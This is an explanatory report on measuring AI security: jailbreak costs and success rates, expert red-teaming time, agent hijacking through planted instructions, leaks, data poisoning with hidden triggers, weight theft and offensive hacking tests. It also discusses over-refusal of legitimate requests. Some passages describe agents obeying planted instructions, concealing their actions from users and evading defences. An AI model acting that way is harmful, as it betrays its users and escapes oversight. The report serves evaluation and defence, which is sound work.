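Each price in the table is the amount FAR.AI spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, gives a lower figure of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber alone. The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working in every area tested, but the technical report doesn't support that. The report counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one area, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology.

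A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it. For this case, FAR.AI worked out a second price:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works

The imagined attacker tries each candidate attack on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the rest on 103 requests, roughly the number needed to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%. The formula also raises the price when the successful attacks are very similar, because variations on one trick exploit the same weakness.

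By this second method, a universal cyber jailbreak costs $206 for Grok 4.5 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cyber is then the most expensive of Grok's four breakable areas to break. Under the simple average, which the $24 figure appears to be, it is the cheapest. An attacker who skipped the quick screening would pay $954 for Grok and about $6,200 for Gemini. FAR.AI cautions that all these prices assume the attacker already has its toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay. The models ranked in the same order under every setting FAR.AI tried.

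FAR.AI found no jailbreaks to divide by in the tests behind the $14,000 figure, so it used a statistical rule of thumb instead. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in every 1,000 would. The $14,000 is the cost of finding one jailbreak at that rate. It is the same for Claude Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol and for Grok 4.5 in biology, so it mostly reflects how many candidates FAR.AI tried. A larger test that also found nothing would have produced a higher figure for the same safeguards.

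### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the results together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires developers to deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered attack of the listed kinds reliably gets dangerous help in the five areas. Developers can meet it with defences that their competitors have already publicly described and deployed, such as independent filters on requests and answers, and monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal signals. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the whole set of attacks, and the other two models did not.

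This standard is a sensible minimum. A company that falls below it has little excuse, and a government could require it in its purchasing rules, as FAR.AI suggests. But a model can meet it and still lack adequate protection, because the standard is based on what other companies have managed to build rather than on how much harm the model could do.

FAR.AI acknowledges that it tested only text conversations and never gave the models tools. It judged whether answers were detailed and relevant, but did not check whether they were correct or measure uplift. Most importantly, it excluded adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. These attacks cost more to run and tend to work best against the models that resist fixed attacks. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that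 FAR.AI had deliberately not made the test as hard as possible.

### Success rates from MLCommons and Scale

Counting universal jailbreaks is unusual. Most tests report what share of attacks succeeded, or what share of answers stayed safe. MLCommons, an industry consortium that writes benchmarks, does the latter. For a draft version of its jailbreak benchmark, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, tested 39 open-weight text models without naming them. They first sent each model a set of 1,200 hazardous prompts as written, then sent the same prompts reworked with each of a set of known attack tactics. The main result is the "resilience gap":

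gap = share of safe answers without an attack − share of safe answers under attack

Under attack, the average share of safe answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1%. Thirty-five of the 39 models got a lower grade, and six of those dropped two levels on a five-level scale.

The gap is useful because it separates a model that gives harmful answers to plain requests from one that does so only under attack. But the judge behind these numbers was poor. On a check set of 921 items reworked with the attack tactics, it passed 17.1% of harmful answers as safe and flagged 29.7% of safe answers as harmful. At that rate, a model whose answers were all safe would score only about 70%. On the plain prompts, the judge flagged just 20% of all answers, so it presumably made fewer false alarms there, and some of the 20-point gap may come from the judge rather than the models. Goel and colleagues accept that the judge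 falls short of what a finished benchmark would need, and they planned a full version for early 2026. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used a stricter design, counting an attack on Anthropic's models as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

None of the benchmark's twelve hazard categories is specifically about cyberattacks, so it is of little use on that subject. Scale, which sells red-teaming to AI developers, businesses and governments, published a test devoted to cyberattacks. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the test's 1,849 human-written prompts, which cover eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Scale ran them against six models in September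 2026. A judge model recorded a violation when an answer was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The highest violation rate was 44%, for an open-weight model. Every closed model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

Scale has a commercial interest in showing that models differ and that testing finds problems, but the direction of its result is plausible, since open-weight models usually run without filters. The size of the result is less certain because each prompt was a single message, while Oathout and colleagues themselves advise testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs code, as attackers use it.

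A low attack success rate can also hide a serious weakness. If one of Scale's 20 tactics always worked on a model and the other 19 never did, the model would score only 5% on prompts spread evenly over the tactics. An attacker who knew the one tactic would still succeed every time. MLCommons had a related problem. Its tactics varied greatly in strength but counted equally, so each weak tactic made every model look safer.

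Even an attack success rate under 1% offers limited protection when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but repetition clearly helps the attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore reports results for different attack budgets. For a budget of 100 attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all 100.

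### Expert time

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long skilled red-teamers need to find a universal jailbreak. Of the measures, this one is closest to an attack by a determined human, because the testers adapt. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies reported that the time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released six months apart. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the increase at 40-fold for certain kinds of request, and adds that the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

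The time needed to bypass safeguards depended heavily on what the testers asked for. Help with biological misuse took about 5 hours to unlock, while other harmful content took 10 minutes, so developers had evidently put most of their effort into biology. Davies also found that a model's general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between models in resistance to jailbreaks, so developers can't expect safeguards to improve by themselves as models get smarter.

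The institute's latest published time for finding a cyber jailbreak is six hours, for GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, even when the model acted as an agent over many steps, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the fix. The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing of GPT-5.6, some within hours. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's own system card, adds that jailbreaking did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks.

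Measuring safeguards by how many hours experts take to break them has drawbacks. Few people have the skill, so another laboratory can't easily repeat the test. A team that has already broken the safeguards on a company's last model starts with a good idea of where to look in the next one. Luck matters too, because the count stops at the first successful attack.

### How the measures disagree

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far the verdict can depend on the measure.

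| Tester | What the testers attacked | Measure | Result for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | The released model with its safeguards, using fixed attacks | Universal jailbreaks and their cost | None found, estimated cost above $14,000 |
| AI Security Institute | Versions before launch, using experts who adapted | Expert time | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, some within hours |
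| OpenAI | Its own set of cyber jailbreaks | Share of requests refused | 59% |
| SecureBio | The model during its limited release, in biology | Share of high-risk prompts refused | 66% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is tied for first place on FAR.AI's leaderboard. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* finds that it refuses far fewer high-risk biology prompts than the best models, which refuse more than 90%. OpenAI reports that it also refuses far fewer cyber jailbreaks than GPT-6 Astra, which refuses 91.5% of the same set.

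These results can all be correct. OpenAI's jailbreak tests in the Astra system card attack the model without the product's protective classifiers, and the 59% probably comes from the same kind of test. FAR.AI attacked the product with its classifiers on. The institute's experts tested versions that OpenAI later repaired, so FAR.AI may have faced stronger safeguards in July. But the exclusion of adaptive attacks probably matters most. Even at $500 an hour, the six hours of work that broke GPT-5.5 would have cost $3,000, far less than FAR.AI's minimum for its successor. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article co-written by one of the leaderboard's researchers, cites GPT-5.6 Sol as the latest advanced model to give cyberattack help under a universal jailbreak.

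Companies can find many reassuring scores to cite. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a security vendor's index of resistance to common attacks, ranked Grok 4.7 High third in a later table, with a score of 93.31. The score alone is not enough to tell whether the developer fixed most of the weaknesses FAR.AI found in Grok 4.5 or the index is an easier test.

FAR.AI's price is the most useful of these measures for estimating what a casual attacker could do, because it covers the whole product and uses a method that others can follow. Expert time is a better measure for estimating what a serious criminal group or a state could do. A success rate is most useful to a developer comparing two versions of its own model on the same prompts, and least useful for comparing companies.

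### Legitimate requests refused

FAR.AI did not measure how often the models turned away honest users, so its results don't show how much Claude Fable 5's perfect record depended on blocking legitimate requests. About two weeks before the tests, Anthropic had restored the model after a disputed bypass, adding a new classifier that looks for attempts to find vulnerabilities or write exploits. According to F5, Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the disputed technique in more than 99% of tests, but acknowledges that it also flags some legitimate coding requests. The classifier passes flagged prompts to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which affects users less than a refusal would.

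Even a small error rate can block many honest users, because they vastly outnumber attackers. Suppose that one security request in 1,000 is malicious, and that a filter stops 99% of the malicious requests and 2% of the legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would stop 99 malicious ones and 1,998 legitimate ones, a ratio of about 1 to 20. The five most cautious models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused far more than 2% of safe requests.

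Oathout and colleagues count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. Scale's testers grade how serious each violation is, and they also write four versions of the same topic with increasing risk to check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. This is harder to game than a plain refusal rate, because a model fails if it refuses all four versions or answers all four. For biology, SecureBio simply reports how often a model refuses high-risk prompts and how often it answers safe ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones, which suggests that its developer chose to let more high-risk prompts through in order to frustrate few scientists. A cyber test could report the same two rates, ideally using requests collected from working defenders.

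Even that pair may not hold for every customer, because OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from accounts it has flagged as potentially high risk. Professional penetration testers seem more likely than most customers to be flagged, since their ordinary work resembles an attack. Safeguard tests run from a new account would then underestimate how often the model refuses the people who need it most.

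### Null results and their shelf life

The AI Security Institute's record of breaking every system it had tested suggests that a jailbreak probably exists even when a red team finds none. A large search is only partly reassuring. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time, equal to about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and the institute's experts still found some before the launch. A null result is stronger evidence when the same team, using the same methods, has recently broken a comparable model. FAR.AI's null results are stronger for this reason, because the same 1,500 attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks in other systems.

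Null results also go out of date as attackers improve. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records that in February 2026 the institute announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A null result from January 2026 could not have taken this method into account, and FAR.AI left it out of its July test because it was too expensive to run at that scale.

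Old attacks also become less effective over time, which makes newer models look better than they are. Developers repair the weaknesses behind widely shared jailbreaks, so FAR.AI adapted public techniques instead of copying them. OpenAI acknowledges a related problem in the Astra system card: it built its fixed set of attacks to break earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score worse than Astra. To check that Astra could resist unfamiliar attacks too, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training. This helps, but testing by an outside team with new attacks would be a better check.

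Finally, the product changes, and not always for the better. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 at the end of June 2026 and Grok 4.5 two weeks later. In biology, the expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, including cyber, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

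## Attack tests in which the user or the developer is the victim

In the tests described so far, the attacker is a customer who wants a model's help to harm somebody else. Other attackers target the customer or the developer. They can plant instructions in an email that a company's AI assistant will read, get private records out of a chatbot, tamper with the data a model learns from, or copy the model's weights from the developer's servers. A model could refuse every harmful request from its users and still be vulnerable to all four attacks.

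### Who gets hurt and who can fix it

| Attack | Adversary | First victim | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user | A third party | Refusal training, classifiers, account bans |
| Agent hijacking | An outsider who writes something the agent reads | The agent's user | Training the model to ignore such instructions, limits on what the agent may do |
| Data extraction | A user or an outsider | Whoever the data belongs to | Keeping private data away from the model, checking what leaves the system |
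| Data poisoning | Someone who can alter the training data | The developer, then every user | Checking where data came from, retraining |
| Weight theft | An intruder or a dishonest employee | The developer, then the public | Ordinary computer security |

Defences against misuse mostly look for dangerous content, but a hijacked agent may do nothing that looks dangerous. In one test scenario, a planted message gets an assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read, so the user misses the deadline. The same action is harmless when the user asks for it, so the model has to work out who is giving the instruction, which is a different skill from recognising a request for malware.

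An agent usually receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. The company that deploys the agent can limit the damage from an attack, for example by requiring a person to approve every payment, but a test of the model alone doesn't measure that protection.

### CAISI's hijacking tests

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes an early government test of hijacking. (NIST has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).) The testers used AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich that simulates workplace, travel, messaging and banking tools. In each scenario, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the material the agent reads contains instructions for a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes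 the malicious task. The agent ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the hardest models to hijack.

The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for this model, using some of the workplace tasks to develop them and others to test them. The best new attack worked 81% of the time against the same model. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they weren't designed for.

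CAISI also repeated its attacks. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% on one try and 80% after 25 tries. Some tasks were much harder than others. The agent often downloaded and ran a hostile program, which can open the user's computer to further attacks, but seldom completed a longer task that involved stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average is a poor measure of the danger because the tasks differ so much in severity.

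In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the US frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

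The ratio alone doesn't show how vulnerable either group was, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI ran the models from local weights, so the tests didn't include any filters on DeepSeek's own service. Outsiders can't download GPT-5 or Opus 4, so CAISI presumably tested those two with whatever protections their developers put around them. The comparison is fair for a company that plans to host a DeepSeek model itself, but less useful for a customer of DeepSeek's service. The announcement was also openly political, with the Commerce Secretary declaring that "American AI dominates".

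At least one Chinese developer has since done better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) tried 31 public hijacking attacks and kept the most effective one for each model, task and route of attack. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. When an automated attacker developed new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed US models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one route of attack, and CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

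### Two public competitions

A small red team can think of only so many attacks, so some testers have invited the public to try. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a competition with the UK's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios. The paper also reports that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded and that every model failed on every type of behaviour that participants targeted.

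In some of the competition's attacks, the participant played the agent's user, for example to get a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. In the others, the participant planted instructions in outside material.

| Goal of the attack | Success as the agent's user | Success through planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Take a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
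| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These rates are per session rather than per attempt, which is presumably why they are higher than the roughly 3% implied by the totals. A developer that tested only for malicious users would have missed the kind of attack to which the agents were more vulnerable.

A second competition, in late 2025, tested only planted instructions. In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide what it had done from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's own summary, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, stresses that participants found at least one working attack on every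 model.

Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the paper, and their companies' models did well. But the participants didn't know which model they were attacking, which makes favouritism less likely. DeepSeek V3.1 failed in every scenario it was tested on, which fits CAISI's earlier finding, but so did Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one turn with the agent. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, while a stranger sending an email would have to guess. However, the rates also include many failed experiments, which lower them. When the organisers reran successful Claude and GPT attacks on the same models, at least half worked again. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. A criminal with one such attack could send it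 to thousands of people without knowing which agent each person uses.

### Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

By 2026, known attacks had largely stopped working on the best models. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that all 140 multi-step attacks failed against web-browsing agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Forty attempts to reproduce well-known published attacks on frontier models also failed.

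Two reports from November 2026 show that such results reveal little about an attacker who adapts. Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, tested its own model and ten others with one fixed message planted in the agent's material (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). In the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used an automated attacker that could revise its attack up to 320 times per scenario. Three models were in both tests.

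| Model | Attacks that succeeded in Reflection's two fixed tests | Scenarios in which Kurakin and colleagues' attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% and 0.2% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% and 0.0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% and 0.0% | 99% |

The most resistant model that Kurakin and colleagues tested, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attacker in 66% of scenarios. They tested no models from Anthropic or OpenAI.

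Persistence only partly explains the gap. The Google attacker tried to trigger harmless actions that the user hadn't requested, so a model couldn't resist the attack by recognising dangerous actions. Google also switched off the defences outside its own models. In a smaller test with malicious goals and those defences on, a weaker attacker with 25 tries beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of 80 scenarios, compared with 99 of 100 for the strongest attacker against the same model in the main test. Neither figure predicts how often attackers will hijack real users' agents, but the results in the first column of the table don't guarantee safety.

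Reflection's results also complicate the comparison between countries. In one test, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B followed the planted message in 32.5% of cases, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did. Adding a short policy to the agent's instructions cut the rate for GPT-OSS-120B to 5.2%, although Reflection tested the policy only against the same fixed message.

An agent can also have a low hijacking rate because it does very little. In Reflection's other test, Nemotron 3 Ultra followed the planted message in only 4.6% of cases, but it completed just 21.7% of its legitimate tasks when nobody was attacking it. A hijacking test should therefore report both the hijacking rate and the task completion rate without an attack, just as a jailbreak test should report how many legitimate requests a model refuses.

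### Leaked and poisoned data

Leaks are fairly easy to test for. Testers can put invented records where an agent can reach them, attack the agent, and check whether any records leak. CAISI did something similar when it added tasks to AgentDojo in which the attacker tried to steal all of a user's cloud files. Such a test covers only the data the agent can reach, not private details the model may have memorised in training.

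Poisoning is much harder to test for. An attacker who controls some of the training data might teach a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Testers who don't know the phrase could question the finished model for months without finding the problem, and the competitions would probably miss it too. A developer can instead test its checks on incoming data by having a red team try to slip harmless, marked material past them. If the checks catch all of it, that is good evidence that poisoned data isn't getting in now, but not that data collected years ago is clean.

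### Microsoft's review of 100 products

The broadest account of red-teaming finished products is Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. It reports that simple, handmade attacks often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones, and that the most effective attacks often combined weaknesses in several parts of a product. In one operation, the team used planted instructions to get a product to write and run code that stole private user data. Testing the model and the software separately could easily have missed this attack.

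Some of the flaws had nothing to do with the model, and better training would not have fixed them. A video-processing product used an outdated component, and an attacker could have used a malicious video file to reach the company's internal resources. The product team updated the component and isolated it from the network. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite outside research in which an eavesdropper could work out the content of encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot from the length of each piece of text sent.

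The review shows that ordinary software flaws matter, but Bullwinkel and colleagues do not count the operations that found one. Only one of their five case studies is about such a flaw, and because they chose the cases to illustrate their lessons, that proportion does not show how often operations find one.

They do show why the two kinds of flaw need different treatment. Updating the outdated component fixed that vulnerability. For hijacking, the advice to product teams is to assume that a model given untrusted material could produce any output and reveal any private information it has been given. Better training and filters make hijacking less likely, but the product still has to be safe when they fail.

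### Stolen weights

Every safeguard result depends on the weights staying secret, because a stolen model runs without the protections the developer runs outside the model. Claude Fable 5's perfect record on FAR.AI's leaderboard would not apply to a stolen copy, but its scores on hacking tests still would. The developer also couldn't fix newly discovered weaknesses in the stolen copy. This is the main reason to include weight theft in a standard for AI red-teaming, even though testing for it is ordinary penetration testing.

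The RAND Corporation has proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers a developer should be able to stop. The lowest level is meant to stop amateurs, the middle levels are for professional criminals and dishonest insiders, and the highest is for the most capable states when stealing the weights is a top priority for them. Hired testers can show that a developer falls short of a level, but if they fail to break in, that is weak evidence that the developer could stop a foreign intelligence service with years to try.

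A developer can also drop on the scale without changing anything. As models get better at hacking, an amateur who uses one may become as dangerous as a professional. A developer whose own model does well on hacking tests has more reason to test its network again, because the weights are worth more to a thief and intruders may soon have similar models.

### One standard or several

The best argument for one standard is that the test results depend on each other. Strong safeguards offer little protection if the model's weights are easy to steal, and a well-secured network doesn't protect a user whose agent follows strangers' instructions. Attackers also combine weaknesses, as Microsoft's team did. With separate standards, each team could assume that another was testing how the parts connect.

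On the other hand, computer security already has mature standards and experienced auditors. For example, auditors already certify companies against ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. An AI standard that covered the same topics would add cost and might contradict the existing one. The two kinds of results should also go to different readers. Customers can use a hijacking rate to choose between models, but a list of vulnerabilities in the network where the weights are stored would mainly help someone trying to steal them.

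Existing standards are well suited to weight theft and outdated components, where testers can confirm that a repair has fixed a specific vulnerability. They are poorly suited to hijacking, because a defence usually only lowers the attack success rate, and a better attacker can raise it again. CAISI raised it from 11% to 81% against an unchanged model. An auditor who only checked that a company had such a defence would learn very little about how well it worked.

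A sensible compromise is a single AI standard that sets its own rules for testing for hijacking and poisoning, and refers to existing standards for networks and ordinary software. It could start from NIST's draft and add a part on protecting an agent's user from outsiders. Companies that deploy agents would have to take on some of the duties in that part, because a model's developer can't decide which records a hospital's assistant is allowed to open.

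## Tests of hacking ability with the safeguards off

Capability tests measure how much hacking a model can do for somebody who has bypassed its safeguards. In April 2026, the best model took over a small, weakly defended practice network in three out of ten attempts. By December, two newer models had broken into a much better defended one in every attempt they finished. The implications for a real company depend on how the testers built the target and what they left out.

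### Why testers switch the safeguards off

With the safeguards on, the score in a hacking test mixes willingness with skill:

score = share of tasks the model attempts × share of attempted tasks it solves

A model that refuses nine in ten hacking tasks and solves the rest gets the same 10% score as a model that attempts every task and solves one in ten. An attacker who jailbreaks the first model gets expert-level hacking help, but jailbreaking the second gains nothing because it already attempts every task.

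Refusals can hide a model's hacking ability from people who test the public product, and this problem gets worse as developers improve their refusal training. GPT-6 Astra refuses most of the requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, but with its cyber safeguards off, it broke into the hardest practice network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built. An outsider who ran the same test on the public product might well have concluded that the model couldn't hack.

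Outsiders can't switch off filters that run on a developer's servers, so these tests usually need the developer's cooperation. For the December results, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards for the riskier kinds of security help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The results therefore describe what an attacker could do after fully jailbreaking the model or stealing its weights, and an ordinary customer would get much less help from it.

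Testers choose from three main designs: puzzles, benchmarks built from real vulnerabilities, and simulated networks. More realistic designs generally cost more to build and run. NIST suggests starting with cheap automated tests, which can indicate that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and paying for more precise ones if the early results are unclear or worrying.

### Puzzle challenges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model attacks a small vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text called the "flag". Security professionals have long used these challenges in competitions. They suit automated testing because a computer can check whether the model submitted the right flag within the allowed number of messages.

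AISI sorts its puzzles into difficulty levels, and no model could complete the expert level before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

A puzzle is a poor imitation of a real break-in because it is designed to have a solution, which guarantees the model a way in. A criminal looking at a company's network has no such guarantee and may spend weeks on a dead end. NIST points out that the software in these challenges is also smaller and simpler than real software, and that the designers want the puzzles to be entertaining.

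Puzzles also test skills one at a time, whereas a real attack may involve dozens of steps across several machines. Suppose a model completes each step of a 32-step attack 95% of the time and any failure ends the attack. It would finish only about 19% of the time (0.95^32). An agent that notices its mistakes and tries another route can do much better, but short puzzles barely test this ability to recover from errors.

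In *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that models often did well on individual tasks but failed when they had to put the tasks in order, follow an operation that branches or repair their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk. But these failures seem to suggest that such tests overestimate it, since a model could pass every one and still be unable to finish an attack.

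Puzzles are most useful for ruling out danger. If a new model does worse on them than publicly available models, NIST considers that some evidence that the new model isn't much better than they are at finding real vulnerabilities. A model that fails puzzles an expert solves quickly will probably also fail at real tasks that take an expert far longer. Neither argument applies to a model that solves nearly all the puzzles.

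### Benchmarks built from real vulnerabilities

Some testers use real software instead of the puzzles. They collect old versions of programs with known flaws, or insert flaws into real code. If the task is to find flaws, they compare the model's answers with a list of the known ones. If the task is to exploit a flaw, they check whether the attack works.

One demanding test, ExploitBench, consists of 20 serious vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites, according to the security vendor MindFort. The vulnerabilities span 13 Chrome releases, and the model has to make real copies of the browser run code of the model's choosing. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

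The same model scored 39.0% on a version of the benchmark rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Part of the drop may come from contamination, because people publish explanations of old vulnerabilities and a model can learn from them in training. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, and the scores on the two versions aren't enough to separate these explanations. Even 39% is a high score for attacks on recent flaws in real software. *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test.

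Contamination can't explain a success against a zero-day, a flaw that nobody knew about. MindFort adds that GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days before its release and combined them in one attack. OpenAI disclosed both to the software's maintainers.

These benchmarks leave out most of the other steps in an attack. The tester picks a vulnerable program and gives it to the model, while a real attacker has to choose a victim, reach the vulnerable machine and then profit from the access. And an exploit for a known flaw works only on machines whose owners haven't installed the fix.

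### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network built for attack exercises. The model gets a goal, such as taking over the network, and has to plan and carry out the whole attack. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that the institute moved from adapting public puzzles to building its own ranges partly because the puzzles were limited in complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

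Most ranges are private, but researchers can use *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab. Leading models completed a substantial share of its attacks on web applications and company-style networks. They also found vulnerabilities outside the benchmark and altered their attack code to get past defences on the machines.

People are the main thing missing from most ranges. A simulated company has no employees to deceive with a fake email, and NIST notes that automated tests of such deception are less mature because they require interaction with humans. Usually nobody defends the range either, so a model can set off every alarm without consequence. In a real network, one noisy action could alert somebody who can disconnect the machine.

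| Design | The model's task | What it leaves out of a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle challenge | Find a hidden flag in a small vulnerable system | Uncertainty about whether a way in exists, long chains of steps, defenders |
| Vulnerability benchmark | Find or exploit flaws in real software | Choosing and reaching a victim, using the access afterwards, defenders |
| Cyber range | Carry out a whole attack on a simulated network | Usually real users, active defenders, and any penalty for being noticed |

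### Design choices that move the score

The same model can score very differently on two tests of the same kind. Appendix E of NIST's draft guidelines on misuse covers the choices that cause much of the difference.

A test should cover the range of tasks that matter in real attacks, because a model can be good at some and much worse at others. NIST notes, for example, that skill at finding memory-management errors in programs is weak evidence of skill at finding design flaws in login systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation, but only 52% on evasion (avoiding detection). Averaging the three scores would give 84% and hide the weakness in evasion, which defenders need to know about.

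A test needs tasks that today's best model can't do in order to measure further improvement. It also needs intermediate levels of difficulty, so that progress shows up before a model can complete the hardest task. Testers can create these levels by varying how much they tell the model about the vulnerability.

**Elicitation.** Testers should get the model to perform about as well as a real attacker could get it to. NIST recommends giving it the tools that a human expert would use, reading records of failed attempts to see what went wrong, and trying different agent software on practice tasks kept separate from the test. Attackers will keep improving their tools after release, so NIST also suggests adding an allowance for later gains.

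Sometimes good elicitation takes little effort. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, retested challenges from an earlier trial in which people with chatbots had almost never solved the harder ones. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Each challenge took under an hour, and all of them cost less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. The newer models were better, but switching from a chatbot that gives advice to an agent that runs its own commands probably mattered too.

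Models do better when they can work for longer. AISI measures this work in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It capped one set of puzzle-like tasks at 2.5 million tokens each, partly because success rates without the cap were too high to be useful. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in every attempt at five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and in every attempt at the sixth once AISI removed it.

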